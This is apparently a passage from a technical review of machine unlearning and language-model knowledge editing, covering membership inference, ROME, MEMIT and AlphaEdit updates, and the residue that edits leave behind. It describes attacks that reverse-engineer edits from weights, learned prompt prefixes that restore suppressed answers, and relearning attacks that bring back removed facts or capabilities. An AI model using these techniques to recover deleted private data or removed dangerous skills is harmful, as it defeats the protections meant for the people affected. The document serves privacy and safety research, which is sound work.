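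The last two columns also leave out false alarms. They show the share of retained examples that the observer labels correctly, so an observer who labelled everything "retained" would score 100%. A rise after an edit could therefore mean that retained examples have become more recognizable, or only that the observer now labels more examples "retained" overall.

Some of these figures are also uncertain, because another table in Fu and colleagues' paper gives results for the same single-model attack after retraining that are exactly two points lower for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and three points lower for TinyImageNet. Averaged over the three datasets, retraining raises the share of retained examples labelled as members by 12.5 points with the higher figures and 10.1 with the lower ones, compared with 7.2 to 9.3 points for the other methods. With either set of figures, SCRUB produces the largest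 rise on TinyImageNet and SISA produces the largest on CIFAR-100.

The F1 score for retained data penalizes two kinds of false alarm without distinguishing them. An example wrongly labelled "retained" may be one the model never saw or one it was supposed to forget. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that deleted examples often still look like retained ones after approximate unlearning. This lowers the F1 score even if the observer can reliably tell retained examples from unseen ones.

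Suppose there are 100 retained, 100 deleted and 100 unseen examples, and the observer correctly labels 90 of the retained ones after either method. After retraining, the observer also mislabels 10 deleted and 20 unseen examples as retained, which gives an F1 score of 82%. After approximate unlearning, the observer mislabels 40 deleted and 10 unseen examples, which gives 75%. The score is lower even though the observer is better at telling retained examples from unseen ones. In Fu and colleagues' CIFAR-100 results, unseen examples are easier to recognize after the approximate methods, with F1 scores of 83.5 to 85.4, against 79.1 after retraining. Retraining's higher score on retained data may therefore come partly from removing the target more thoroughly, rather than from exposing the retained data more.

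Overfitting is another possible explanation. The retrained ResNet-18 classified 98.2% of retained CIFAR-100 photographs correctly but only 31.1% of new ones, a gap of 67 points. The gap was 66 points after Sparsity, 60 after gradient ascent and 54 after SCRUB. These four methods rank in the same order in the last column of the table. SISA does not fit the pattern, and the match is weaker on TinyImageNet. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, Fu and colleagues varied the overfitting directly. The F1 score for retained data was 45.3 when neither model overfitted much, 51.2 when only the original did, 57.6 when only the edited model did, and 59.2 when both did. Overfitting in the edited model therefore made a large difference even when the unlearning method stayed the same.

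Such large gaps also make the results hard to apply to good models. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 that classified 70.9% of new photographs correctly, more than twice as many.

A finer test is whether exposure rises with fidelity among the approximate methods. Accuracy on the deleted data is a rough measure of fidelity, since it should match the retrained model's. On CIFAR-100, the retrained model's accuracy is 31.1%, compared with 29.4% for Sparsity, 45.7% for SCRUB and 51.4% for gradient ascent. Sparsity is the closest and also has the highest F1 score of the three methods for retained data. On CINIC-10, Sparsity is furthest from the retrained model, at 47.9% against 61.3%, but still has the highest F1 score, so these six cases show no consistent trend.

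Fu and colleagues describe their results as an extension of the privacy onion effect from individual examples to the whole retained set. The two findings are hard to reconcile. Fu and colleagues removed about 2% of the data at random in their main tests, but Carlini and colleagues found almost no effect from removing a random 10%. When Fu and colleagues chose which examples to remove, the F1 score for retained CIFAR-10 data was 59.1 after they deleted the most vulnerable examples and 81.3 after they deleted the least vulnerable. The onion effect would suggest the opposite order, although confusion between deleted and retained examples may account for some of the difference.

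### A small language model

Fu and colleagues also tested Pythia-70m, a language model with 70 million parameters, fine-tuned to classify text. They removed 2% of the texts in either SST5, a collection of film-review sentences, or News20, a collection of newsgroup posts. They used retraining and two approximate methods, gradient ascent and negative preference optimization, which treats the deleted texts as examples of answers to avoid. Both approximate methods included further training on the retained texts.

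At a 5% false alarm rate, retraining exposed the most retained data on SST5 but the least on News20. The observer found 26.6% of the retained SST5 sentences after retraining, 24.6% after negative preference optimization and 8.7% after gradient ascent. For the retained News20 documents, the figures were 9.7%, 23.0% and 19.2%, respectively. By F1 score, retraining and negative preference optimization were almost equal on News20, at 67.0 and 67.2.

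These models choose among five or twenty labels, so the results are weak evidence about chatbots that write text. Hayes and colleagues tested a much larger generative model, PaLM 2, but attacked only the data they had deleted from it. Fu and colleagues expect an attack on large generative models to need different signals, such as changes in the probability of each successive word. Existing membership attacks on such models perform poorly, partly because texts inside and outside the training data share so many phrases.

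### Would a second training run reveal as much?

Retraining a model after deleting data usually also changes the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the examples. An observer who compares the models from before and after may therefore be exploiting differences caused by the new seed rather than by the deletion.

To separate the two, researchers could run a simple control in which they train two models on the full dataset with different seeds and give both to the attacker. If the attack did as well on this pair as on the original and retrained models, the deletion would explain none of the gain. Neither Xue and colleagues nor Fu and colleagues ran this control, but their results and those of Hayes and colleagues give some idea of what the result might be.

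Chance in training affects membership attacks. Hayes and colleagues trained 100 models and made each unlearn the same photograph, varying only the order of the training batches. The attack was usually confident that the photograph had been in the data, but it reached the wrong conclusion for ten of the models. For retained rather than deleted data, there is good reason to expect that a new seed changes predictions less on members than on non-members, because two networks that both fit every training photograph must agree on those photographs but can disagree on new ones.

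The size of the deletion also seems to matter little. Xue and colleagues doubled the deleted share from 5% to 10% for both the target and the substitute models. On CIFAR-10, balanced accuracy rose from 0.939 to 0.943 with ResNet18 and from 0.914 to 0.922 with All-CNN. On SVHN, it fell slightly with both networks. Fu and colleagues found that their attack worked better with larger deletions but lost only a little accuracy when the deleted share was as small as 0.1%. If the deletion produced most of the signal, the signal should fade as the deletion shrinks, whereas a signal from the new seed would stay roughly constant.

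A rough calculation made for this report estimates how much seeing a second model could help an observer, even if nothing had been deleted. It assumes that each model gives the observer a score that follows a bell curve of the same width for members and non-members, and that the random errors in the two scores are independent. With single-model accuracies of 0.842 and 0.858, the best combination of the two scores would reach 0.929, against a measured 0.939. For All-CNN on CIFAR-10, the calculation gives 0.909 against a measured 0.914. On SVHN, it gives 0.77 and 0.76 for the two networks, while the attack reached 0.82 with each. The calculation cannot replace the control, because the errors are not really independent, as a photograph that is easy for one model is usually easy for the other. But it shows that gains of the size seen on CIFAR-10 could arise without any deletion.

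In one setting, the two training runs also differed in some other way. After retraining without 5% of CIFAR-10, ResNet18's accuracy on validation photographs dropped from 81.3% to 67.1%. Removing so little data should lower accuracy far less. Xue and colleagues attribute the drop to the network's complexity, but the same network lost only 0.6 points on SVHN. The retrained model did even worse on the deleted photographs, at 59.2%, although it had trained on neither set. If the deleted photographs had been a random sample, the two figures should have been close. A model that has become this much worse at classifying new photographs will have changed its confidence in many of them, which makes non-members easier to spot. But the drop cannot explain the whole effect, because the second model helped just as much on SVHN, where accuracy hardly changed.

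There is also some evidence that a new seed is not necessary. Xue and colleagues found their attack more accurate than the other membership attacks they tried even on approximate methods, which start from the original model's weights. They also used influence functions to estimate, without retraining, how a deletion would change a single model's predictions. The estimated changes were typically smaller for retained photographs than for unseen ones. This is partly because the formula multiplies the effect of the deletion by the slope of the loss on the photograph. That slope is close to zero when the model already fits the photograph almost perfectly. By the same reasoning, any other small change to the weights would affect retained photographs less.

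Releasing a second model exposes the people whose data stay in it, whatever the cause, but what the experiments show about fidelity depends on the cause. If a new seed accounts for most of the gain, a company that retrained every month on unchanged data would expose its users about as much as one honouring deletion requests. An exact editor that reuses the randomness of the original run, like the one Ullah and colleagues designed, could then be as faithful as independent retraining while giving the observer less to compare.

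## What edits to a language model's stored facts reveal

When a company retrains a model to delete data, the new random seed may change the model as much as the deletion does. Editing a stored fact avoids this problem because the editor calculates a change to a few weight matrices and leaves the rest alone, so any difference between the two versions comes from the edit. Researchers have found that this difference can identify the edited fact almost completely, but it reveals far less about the facts the edit preserves.

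### A layer as a table of keys and values

A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector, which it updates layer by layer. Locate-then-edit methods first find the layers that matter most for a fact, then treat a matrix W in one of those layers as a lookup table that maps a key k to a value v = Wk. For a fact about the Space Needle, the key is the layer's internal vector at the last token of the name. Later layers use the value to produce an answer such as Seattle.

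To change the answer to Paris, the editor searches for a value v* that makes the model give the new answer, then changes W so that k produces v*. All keys pass through the same weights, so a change made for one key usually affects others. To limit the damage, the editor collects a sample of keys to preserve, K₀, usually by running Wikipedia text through the model. The matrix C = K₀K₀ᵀ summarizes how heavily these keys use each direction.

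ROME, the method behind Meng and colleagues' Space Needle edit, gives the edited key exactly its new value and disturbs the preserved keys as little as possible in total squared error. If r = v* − Wk is the required change, the update is

ΔW = r kᵀC⁻¹ / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

Suppose there are five preserved keys, four equal to (1, 0) and one equal to (0, 1), so C is diagonal with entries 4 and 1. The edited key is (1, 1), and its value must change by (5, 10). The formula gives ΔW with rows (1, 4) and (2, 8). The output for the edited key changes by (1 + 4, 2 + 8) = (5, 10), as required. The output for the common key (1, 0) changes by only (1, 2), while the output for the rare key (0, 1) changes by (4, 8). Both rows of ΔW are multiples of the same vector, so the update has rank one.

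MEMIT, a later method from the same group, makes many edits at once. With the edited keys as the columns of K and the required changes as the columns of R,

ΔW = R Kᵀ (C + K Kᵀ)⁻¹.

This update balances the new facts against the preserved keys, so it need not reach every new value exactly.

AlphaEdit, which Fang and colleagues published in 2025, is designed to leave the preserved keys untouched. It uses a projection P that keeps only the part of a vector at right angles to every preserved key:

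ΔW = R KᵀP (K KᵀP + I)⁻¹.

If every preserved key is a multiple of (1, 0), P keeps only the second coordinate. For an edited key of (1, 3) and the same required change, ΔW has rows (0, 1.5) and (0, 3). The output for (1, 0) does not change. The output for the edited key changes by (4.5, 9), 90% of the required amount. The identity matrix I, which keeps the calculation stable, causes the shortfall.

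### What the weight change carries

In the ROME example, multiplying ΔW by C gives the rows (4, 4) and (8, 8), which are multiples of the edited key (1, 1). *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (Sun, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses this property to identify edited subjects. It assumes an observer who has the weights from before and after the edit and knows the editing method and C.

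For MEMIT, a standard matrix identity turns the update into

ΔW = R (I + KᵀC⁻¹K)⁻¹ KᵀC⁻¹.

Multiplying by C removes the last factor, so every row of ΔW C is a combination of the edited keys. The rank of ΔW normally equals the number of edits. Under AlphaEdit, the observer recovers only the part of each key that remains after the projection, but this is usually enough.

A key identifies its subject because, at the edited layer, it depends mainly on the subject's name and little on the rest of the sentence. The observer can so calculate keys for a list of candidate subjects and measure how much of each key lies in the recovered space. The score ranges from 0, for a key at right angles to the space, to 1, for a key entirely within it.

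Sun and colleagues tested this on three language models with six to eight billion parameters. They made 100 simultaneous edits from CounterFact, a standard collection of invented replacement facts, then tried to identify the subjects from a list of about 2,000 names. The table shows the percentage they identified, along with the results for an observer who compares only the two models' outputs.

| Model | MEMIT, from weights | MEMIT, from outputs | AlphaEdit, from weights | AlphaEdit, from outputs |
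|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 95 | 88 | 96 | 86 |
| Llama 3 | 99 | 68 | 99 | 45 |
| Qwen2.5 | 94 | 59 | 95 | 51 |

For single ROME edits, the method identified the edited subject from the weights in every trial. It needs a list of candidates that includes the right subjects, but expanding that list to ten million names lowered the success rate by at most 3%.

Recovering the rest of the fact is harder. Editing makes a model unusually certain of its new answer, so the observer looks for the question on which the model's uncertainty fell most. They can then ask the original model that question to get the old answer. With 100 MEMIT edits on CounterFact, Sun and colleagues recovered 32% to 35% of the old answers on their first guess and 74% to 81% within 20 guesses.

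A more faithful edit can tell an observer more about which key was edited. Exactly one update gives the edited key its new value while disturbing the preserved keys as little as possible in total, and ROME chooses it. Anyone who knows C can work back from this update to the direction of the edited key. An editor willing to disturb the preserved keys more can choose an update that points in a different direction.

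Sun and colleagues' defence, subspace camouflage, takes this approach. It mixes the edited key with the key of an unrelated decoy subject, then calculates an update that still gives the edited key the required change. In the ROME example, adding a decoy key (1, −1) in equal proportion gives (2, 0), and the new ΔW has rows (5, 0) and (10, 0). The output for the edited key still changes by (5, 10), but the observer recovers the direction (1, 0). The total squared disturbance to the five preserved keys rises from 100 to 500, and the decoy's output unintentionally changes by (5, 10) too.

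The experiments show a similar trade-off. With 100 MEMIT edits to Llama 3 and no camouflage, the true subjects had an average rank of 51 among the 2,000 candidates, which is about as good as an observer can do. With five times as much decoy as true key, their average rank was 394, compared with about 1,000 for guessing, and the edits worked as well as before. With seven times as much decoy as true key, AlphaEdit's success rate fell from 94% to 46%. Camouflage protects single edits less well. For ROME on CounterFact, the true subject still ranked 17th on average with nine times as much decoy, so an observer could check the top few dozen names.

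### Recovering an edit without the old weights

Someone who never had the original model can still recover part of an edit. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained part of a model to name the new answer from the edited matrix alone, without seeing the question. It was right for 89% to nearly 100% of edits, depending on the model and editing method, and almost as often for kinds of facts not in its training examples. However, those examples were 600 edited versions of the same layer, which would be hard to produce without the original model.

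Youssef and colleagues restore the old answer without any training. They use singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into rank-one pieces ordered by size. An edit has to make the new answer very prominent, so it often dominates the largest pieces. In GPT2-XL, the largest piece pointed in almost the same direction as the ROME update, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. In Llama 3, the edit was spread over several pieces. Removing the largest 10 to 15 pieces recovered the original model's next token for 94% of edited facts in GPT2-XL, 80% in GPT-J and Llama 3, and 63% in Qwen2.5.

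Prompts can have a similar effect. Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, used 1,000 edited facts to learn a prefix that makes an edited model return to its old answers, and tested it on 1,000 other edited facts. Across three models and five editing methods, a prefix made of freely chosen input vectors restored 80% of the original model's top predictions, while one made of ordinary text restored 49%. Learning the prefix requires the old answers to the training facts and access to the edited model's internals, but anyone who can query the model can then use the text version.

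All of these results are about exposing the target of an edit: the edited subject, the question about it, and its old or new answer. None shows that an edit exposes anything about the facts the model was supposed to keep.

### What an edit reveals about the facts it preserves

If an update ΔW satisfies ΔW k₀ = 0 for every preserved key k₀, then each preserved key is at right angles to every row of ΔW. An observer who subtracts the old weights from the new ones can therefore find directions in which the preserved keys have no component. In the AlphaEdit example, the rows are multiples of (0, 1), so every preserved key must be a multiple of (1, 0). This argument is a new derivation from the update formula, not a published result.

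A more faithful edit exposes more retained content in the narrow sense that an observer can infer more about the keys it preserves. A rank-one update can be written as ΔW = σ a uᵀ, where a and u are vectors of length 1 and σ is the size of the update. If the update changes the output for a preserved key k₀ by at most η, the component of k₀ along u is at most η/σ in magnitude. For updates of the same size, a smaller η therefore gives the observer a tighter limit on this component.

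In practice, the limit rules out very little. In two dimensions, ruling out one direction leaves only one other, but *Diagnosing Hidden Instabilities in Model Editing via Uncertainty Quantification* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses layers with more than 10,000 input dimensions. A random vector of length 1 in 10,000 dimensions typically has a component of only about 0.01 in any given direction, so learning that this component is zero hardly narrows down the vector. Even 100 edits rule out at most 1% of the dimensions.

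The observer could usually have worked out the same directions before the edit. Editors normally estimate C from public text, and Sun and colleagues found that their attack on MEMIT worked about as well with 100 text samples as with 100,000. Which of three public collections the samples came from made little difference. Anyone with the original model can run such text through it and see which directions the keys avoid. The keys show how the model represents subjects but don't show which facts it has stored about them.

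If the editor uses only the original weights, the target and public text, an observer who already has all three learns nothing new from the edited model, by the data-processing argument for forget-only editors. But an observer who does not know the target gets a clue about where to look. For example, if the weight change shows that a company removed one employee's phone number, the observer might think to ask the original model for the numbers of that person's colleagues. The original model would have given the same answers before the edit, but the observer might never have asked.

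A company that estimated C from private documents would reveal slightly more. In the ROME example, an observer who knows that the edited key is (1, 1) and that C is diagonal can deduce from rows proportional to (1, 4) that C's first diagonal entry is four times its second. The observer might not be able to learn this statistic about the private documents from the original weights alone. But C combines the keys from many texts, and recovering all of it, up to its overall scale, would generally take about as many edits with known subjects as the layer has input dimensions.

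A more faithful knowledge edit should expose less to an observer who can only query the model before and after the edit. If every answer outside the target stays the same, comparing those answers reveals nothing new, so anything new the observer learns from them must come from the edit's side effects. Perfect retraining offers no such protection, as the median example showed.

### How faithful knowledge edits are in practice

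Such side effects are common, even with methods designed to prevent them. AlphaEdit relies on directions that no preserved key uses, but Liu, Liu and Li (2026) point out in *BetaEdit* that such directions usually do not exist, because keys from a large sample of text use every direction at least slightly. AlphaEdit therefore treats directions that the keys use very little as unused, and each edit slightly changes the outputs it was meant to preserve. Liu, Liu and Li call this drift in the model's outputs "knowledge leakage", a term that does not refer here to disclosure to an observer.

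The drift builds up. Over 2,000 sequential edits to Llama 3, AlphaEdit often disturbed the preserved outputs more than MEMIT did. After 5,000 CounterFact edits, none of AlphaEdit's edits still worked in Llama 3 or Qwen3, though 96% did in GPT-J. BetaEdit adds a penalty for disturbing the preserved keys and also protects earlier edits. After 10,000 edits, 73% to 86% of its edits still worked, but Llama 3's accuracy on unrelated CounterFact prompts fell from 21.8% to 10.2%.

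The approximation also weakens the argument about which directions the preserved keys avoid. Gu and colleagues find that AlphaEdit fully protects fewer than 20 of the more than 10,000 dimensions. A preserved key can have small components in all the others, so an observer cannot assume that these are exactly zero.

A single edit can also have side effects that the usual tests miss. Gu and colleagues describe an edit that changed the team a model associated with the basketball player Klay Thompson. The edit got perfect scores for success and locality, but the model's answer about Thompson's teammate Stephen Curry then included a championship with the Toronto Raptors, a team Curry never played for. They also measured how consistently models answered reworded versions of a question, and found that editing generally made the models more uncertain.

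Stronger protection for unrelated entities can prevent an edit from working. Gu and colleagues added a penalty to ROME for overlap between the update and the keys of five unrelated entities. When the weight on this penalty exceeded 0.05, the search for an update did not converge within 1,000 steps, although the recommended number is 25.

Other tests show that edits often fail to change the target fully. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, put text related to the old answer before the question. When the text was a Wikipedia summary about the old answer, Llama 3 gave that answer again in 73% of cases after AlphaEdit and 55% after ROME, although every edit had passed the standard test. The researchers kept only cases in which an edit by ROME, MEMIT or an older method had already failed in this way, so these rates don't apply to edits in general.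 Anyone using this approach must also suspect beforehand what the old answer was.

An edited model may also repeat the new answer without treating it as a fact. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) edited models to say, for example, that the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue was English, then asked them to complete a sentence about what it was not. After MEMIT edits from CounterFact, Llama 3 gave the new answer to 98% of the ordinary questions and 69% of the negated ones. On another dataset, the figure for negated questions was only 6%, so the problem depends heavily on the dataset. After MEMIT edits from CounterFact, Qwen2.5 gave the new answer 93% of the time when asked directly, but when asked whether the new facts were true, it accepted them only 37% of the time.

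None of these studies measures whether an edit makes unedited facts easier to recover. In the closest experiment, Baser and colleagues applied prefixes learned from edited models to the original, unedited models. On average, the share of factual questions answered correctly rose from 36% to 55%. The prefixes therefore brought out facts that ordinary prompts had missed, but because these models had not been edited, the gain does not show that an edit made facts easier to recover. Part of the gain may also come from the style of the answers. Under a stricter measure, which counted an answer only if the response began with it, the average rose more, from 21% to 51%.

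A direct test would start with facts that the original model contains but does not readily output. Researchers would edit other facts, then check whether an observer with both the original and edited models could recover more of the unedited facts than an observer with only the original. Comparing edits of different fidelity would show whether the more faithful ones exposed more.

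## What imprecise unlearning and capability removal leave exposed

Less faithful edits may reveal less to an observer about the retained content, but the strongest reason not to prefer them is that they often leave the target in the model. An edited model can pass the usual tests even though someone with access to its weights can still recover what the edit should have removed.

### Facts that come back

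*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) defines removal by what the weights contain rather than by what the model answers. Take a question whose answer nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949, and treat the answer Y as random. An unlearning method U removes the fact from the trained weights θ if and only if the mutual information I(U(θ); Y) = 0. This means that if the true answer had been 1949, the edited weights would differ only through chance in training. A model that declines to answer fails this test if its weights still depend on the date.

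Nobody can calculate this quantity for a large language model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it. They removed a set of unrelated facts from Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), retrained the model on four fifths of them, and tested it on the remaining 157 questions. Learning one random birthday does not help a model guess another, so any untaught facts the model recovered must still have been in its weights. Across three unlearning methods and four sets of facts, the edited model reached at least 88% of the accuracy the original model reached after the same retraining.

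This ratio slightly overstates the recovery because the questions were multiple-choice. With four options, if the original model scores 70% and the edited one scores 62%, the ratio is 89%, but the edited model has recovered only 82% of the original's accuracy above guessing.

The failure persists even when unlearning does not protect retained knowledge. Deeb and Roger made one method so aggressive that accuracy on the retained questions fell to 25%, and retraining still brought back much of the removed knowledge. In that case, damaging the retained knowledge made the removed knowledge little harder to recover. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2026) also found that a little fine-tuning restores the original behaviour of models that appear to have forgotten.

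### Residue behind matching outputs

Residue can also show which data a company deleted. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Reminiscence Attack on Residuals*, consider an observer who has the edited model but not the original. A model usually relearns deleted material more readily than it learns something new, and the attack relies on this difference. They tested it on eleven approximate methods, ten for each kind of deletion. The table gives the attack's balanced accuracy in percent, where 50 is guessing. CIFAR-20 is CIFAR-100 with its classes merged into 20 broad ones.

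| Deleted data | After retraining | After approximate methods | After Xiao and colleagues' own method |
|---|---|---|---|
| One class, CIFAR-20 | 50.0 | 63.3 to 95.5 | 52.3 |
| One class, CIFAR-100 | 50.0 | 60.2 to 89.2 | 50.7 |
| Random 10%, CIFAR-10 | 50.3 | 50.4 to 58.4 | 50.5 |
| Random 10%, CIFAR-20 | 51.4 | 53.2 to 75.3 | 53.8 |

Deleted classes are easier to detect than scattered deleted photographs, because the edited model often still groups the members of a deleted class together in its hidden layers. Each figure for classes comes from 50 trials, so differences of a few points could easily be due to chance.

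One of the methods trains the model on random labels for the deleted photographs. On CIFAR-20, the attack identified the deleted class with 95.5% accuracy, even though the edit looked very faithful. The edited model's accuracy on new, deleted and retained photographs was within 0.6 points of the retrained model's. Across the methods, the attack worked better the more the hidden layers differed from those of a retrained model, with a correlation of 0.88, so lower fidelity, when measured inside the model, went with greater exposure of the target.

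Xiao and colleagues' own method avoids this without full retraining. It first pushes the hidden representations of the deleted data away from their original values, then fine-tunes the model on the retained data, using 2% to 12% of the computation needed for retraining. Hayes and colleagues suspect that this kind of fine-tuning exposes retained examples. Xiao and colleagues attacked only the deleted data, so their results do not show whether protecting it left the retained data more exposed.

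### Edits to weights with known contents

Researchers usually cannot check whether an edit changes the right weights, because they do not know which weights hold a given fact. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) built models in which those weights are known. They continued training two OLMo language models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on text that included the personal details of 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and let training on each group's details change only its own randomly scattered 5% of the eligible weights. The details of three groups were the targets for unlearning, and the rest were to be retained.

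They then tested AlphaEdit and two other methods, MemFlex and SimNPO. MemFlex looks for the parts of the model where the target and the retained content require different changes, and edits only those. SimNPO is a variant of negative preference optimization. For comparison, they added an "oracle", a simple method restricted to changing the weights that hold the target.

Precision here is the probability that a random weight from the target's share shows stronger signs of editing than a random weight from elsewhere, so 0.5 means no aim at all. These are the results for removing email addresses from the larger model:

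| Method | Precision | Target text the model still reproduced | Change in general-knowledge score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 37.1% | +0.2 |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 1.6% | −1.5 |
| SimNPO | 0.512 | 9.8% | −28.8 |
| Oracle | 0.911 | 1.6% | −1.5 |

Boglioni and colleagues next trained each edited model briefly on other people's details and counted how many of the 100 target people's addresses reappeared. Many came back after AlphaEdit and MemFlex, fewer after SimNPO, and fewest after the oracle, which had removed them in the right place.

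The experiment does not prove that precision was the reason. The oracle scored high by design, and it used a different training objective from the other methods. SimNPO was barely more precise than MemFlex but resisted recovery much better, and it matched the oracle on phone and driver's licence numbers. MemFlex leaked no phone numbers from the larger model. A cleaner test would run the oracle's procedure on an equally large random set of weights. Ordinary training may also spread a fact so widely that no small set of weights holds it.

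SimNPO's result is another reason not to treat fidelity as a single scale. In the larger model, SimNPO protected the target fairly well but badly damaged general knowledge.

After the oracle's edit, the larger model gave the correct retained details with 99.9% probability. A developer would count this as success, but a person whose phone number is among those details might not. The high probability counts as exposure only if the edit raised it. Even then, the edit's precision would be an unlikely cause, since SimNPO's figure was 100%. A simpler explanation is that both methods train further on the retained details.

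### Why a skill has no clean edge

Capability removal raises a different problem because its target is a skill or a field of knowledge rather than a list of examples. Deeb and Roger's test works because one person's birthday can't be inferred from another's. If someone retrains a model on half of organic chemistry and it improves at the other half, it may have generalized from the first half rather than recovered removed knowledge. Deeb and Roger therefore had to filter skill-based questions out of one of their datasets.

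The target may also share features with things the model should keep. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, derive a limit for diffusion models, which generate images from text. Suppose a developer wants a model to stop drawing horses but still draw donkeys. In one layer of the model, the horse region consists of the activations, or internal values, that occur when the model draws a horse, plus all points within a set distance of them. The entanglement coefficient κ is the share of this region's volume that other concepts' regions also cover.

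An edit is ε-robust if no prompt produces a horse with a probability above ε. Let γ be the average distance by which the edit moves the activations for prompts about other concepts. The theorem states that

γ ≥ κ(1 − ε)/L.

It rests on two main assumptions:

1. Moving an activation by one unit changes the probability of a horse by at most L. Reducing that probability from 1 to ε therefore takes a movement of at least (1 − ε)/L.
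2. A robust edit moves every activation in the horse region by some minimum distance, even when the activation comes from a prompt about a donkey.

With κ = 0.8, ε = 0.05 and L = 0.0034, activations for other concepts must move by about 224 units on average. If κ is above zero, no edit can erase horses perfectly without changing anything else.

The theorem depends heavily on the second assumption, which rules out an edit that treats horse and donkey prompts differently when their activations are close. The proof also has to convert κ, a share of the horse region, into a share of the prompts about other concepts, and the two can be very different. If donkeys are the only one of 1,000 other concepts to overlap with horses, κ could be 0.8 while at most one in 1,000 of the other prompts falls in the overlap. The regularity assumption that Wang and colleagues add to the full proof would have to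 exclude such cases. The theorem is therefore better as an account of why damage spreads to similar concepts than as a universal limit.

The experiments do show a trade-off in current methods. Wang and colleagues tested thirteen methods on five targets, and none erased more than 90% of the target on average while preserving more than 80% of the model's success with related concepts. STEREO, one of the most aggressive, erased 99.8% but preserved only 18.0%. SEOT preserved 85.1% and erased 82.6%, but the target still appeared in 24.5% of images from prompts that only hinted at it, such as a jockey at a racetrack.

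The evidence that overlap determines the damage is weaker. STEREO moved the activations of related concepts by 76 units when the target was a castle (overlap κ = 0.27) and by 257 when it was a dog (κ = 0.89), roughly in proportion to κ. But it preserved only 32% of success on concepts related to the castle, despite the small overlap. For five more targets, with κ from 0.37 to 0.83, average preservation across four methods fell only from 65.0% to 58.8%. Measuring κ earlier in the drawing process also raises the estimate for castles from 0.27 to 0.77.

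The theorem compares the edited model with the original, not with one retrained without the removed data. A model that had never seen a horse might also draw worse donkeys. Shilov and colleagues found a similar effect in text: leaving only biology articles out of a model's training data also made it worse at predicting text about medicine, chemistry and the environment. Some damage to neighbouring knowledge can therefore occur even with perfect retraining.

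### Training a model so that part of it can be removed

If a finished model has no clean boundary, a developer can try to create one during training. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced this idea by controlling which weights each piece of training data can change. In Shilov and colleagues' version, Selective Gradient Masking, text labelled as unwanted changes only a reserved set of weights. For some of the text labelled as safe, the method switches those weights off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. All other text can change every weight.

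The third group matters because labels are never perfect. Once the reserved weights begin to specialize in the unwanted subject, unlabelled text on that subject mostly changes those weights too. Shilov and colleagues tested this by leaving 20% of the Spanish text in their bilingual model unlabelled, about 144 million tokens. After they removed the reserved weights, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. This leakage shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

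To look for residue in the biology experiment, they measured how much biology text each model needed before it predicted such text as well as a model trained on everything:

| Method | Biology text needed (million tokens) |
|---|---|
| RMU, applied after training | 13 |
| Leaving out biology articles | 85 |
| Leaving out biology and related subjects | 92 |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 92 |

RMU disrupts a trained model's internal activations on the unwanted subject, and its effects wore off about seven times faster than those of Selective Gradient Masking. The masked model relearned no faster than the filtered models, even though it had seen all the articles labelled as biology and they had seen none. Part of its resistance may reflect slightly weaker general performance. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with a filtered model that they had stopped training early to make it equally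 weak, the difference from the milder filter disappeared in the later stages.

Selective Gradient Masking requires about 5% more compute to reach the same general performance. The biology model had only 254 million parameters, and the researchers measured how well it predicted text rather than whether it could do biological work. The results don't show that the method would remove a dangerous skill from a frontier model.

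### What an edit discloses about its target

Even if nobody can recover the removed answer, an observer may be able to tell what the developer chose to remove. Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025) measured this on 258 edited models in *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*. In the working version of the study, *FUMA*, they typically removed one question and its answer from Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and asked an observer to pick the removed question from five candidates. An observer with the weights succeeded 99% of the time, while one who read the model's answers succeeded 22.5% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. With 1,000 candidates, the observer with the weights still succeeded 98% of the time.

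The 99% success rate depends on the edit being stored in a small set of added weights that the observer could examine separately. An observer who used only the model's main weights succeeded 33% of the time. Access to the original model also helped. An observer who measured how poorly the edited model predicted each question succeeded 19.8% of the time, and comparing that measurement with the original model's raised the rate to 49.3%.

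Deepak and colleagues describe a trade-off between unlearning and detectability because longer unlearning made the removed question stand out more. But longer unlearning is not the same as a more faithful edit. A model retrained without the question never goes through the unlearning process that made the question stand out. The disclosure they measured therefore comes from a particular way of suppressing the answer, and a more precise edit need not cause it.

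Methods that teach a model to refuse can reveal more, even to an observer who sees only text. Suppose a hospital's assistant answers questions about a patient's broken arm but refuses any about HIV treatment. The refusal suggests the connection between the patient and HIV that the hospital wanted to hide. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (Au, Kurmanji and colleagues, 2026) tested an observer who knew some retained questions but none of the removed ones. On three benchmark datasets, the observer identified the subjects of the removed questions with 100% accuracy and reconstructed up to 95% of the questions.

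Limiting refusals to the target may make it easier to identify. Au and colleagues found that refusals about one pair of entities often spread to other pairs that included one of the two, which made the target harder to identify. Refusing only on the right pair would remove that confusion. By contrast, a model retrained without the topic should treat it like any other topic it had never encountered.

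An observer can also learn merely that a model was edited, which is a weaker disclosure. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) detected signs of unlearning even in a model's answers to questions unrelated to the target.

Claims about what a precise capability removal would reveal are still mostly conjecture. If a model handled medicine and chemistry well but failed at one narrow area of virology, a user could infer what its developer considered dangerous. Retraining on filtered data would not hide this, because the retrained model would also lack that knowledge. But the information might be of little use if the developer had already published its safety policy.

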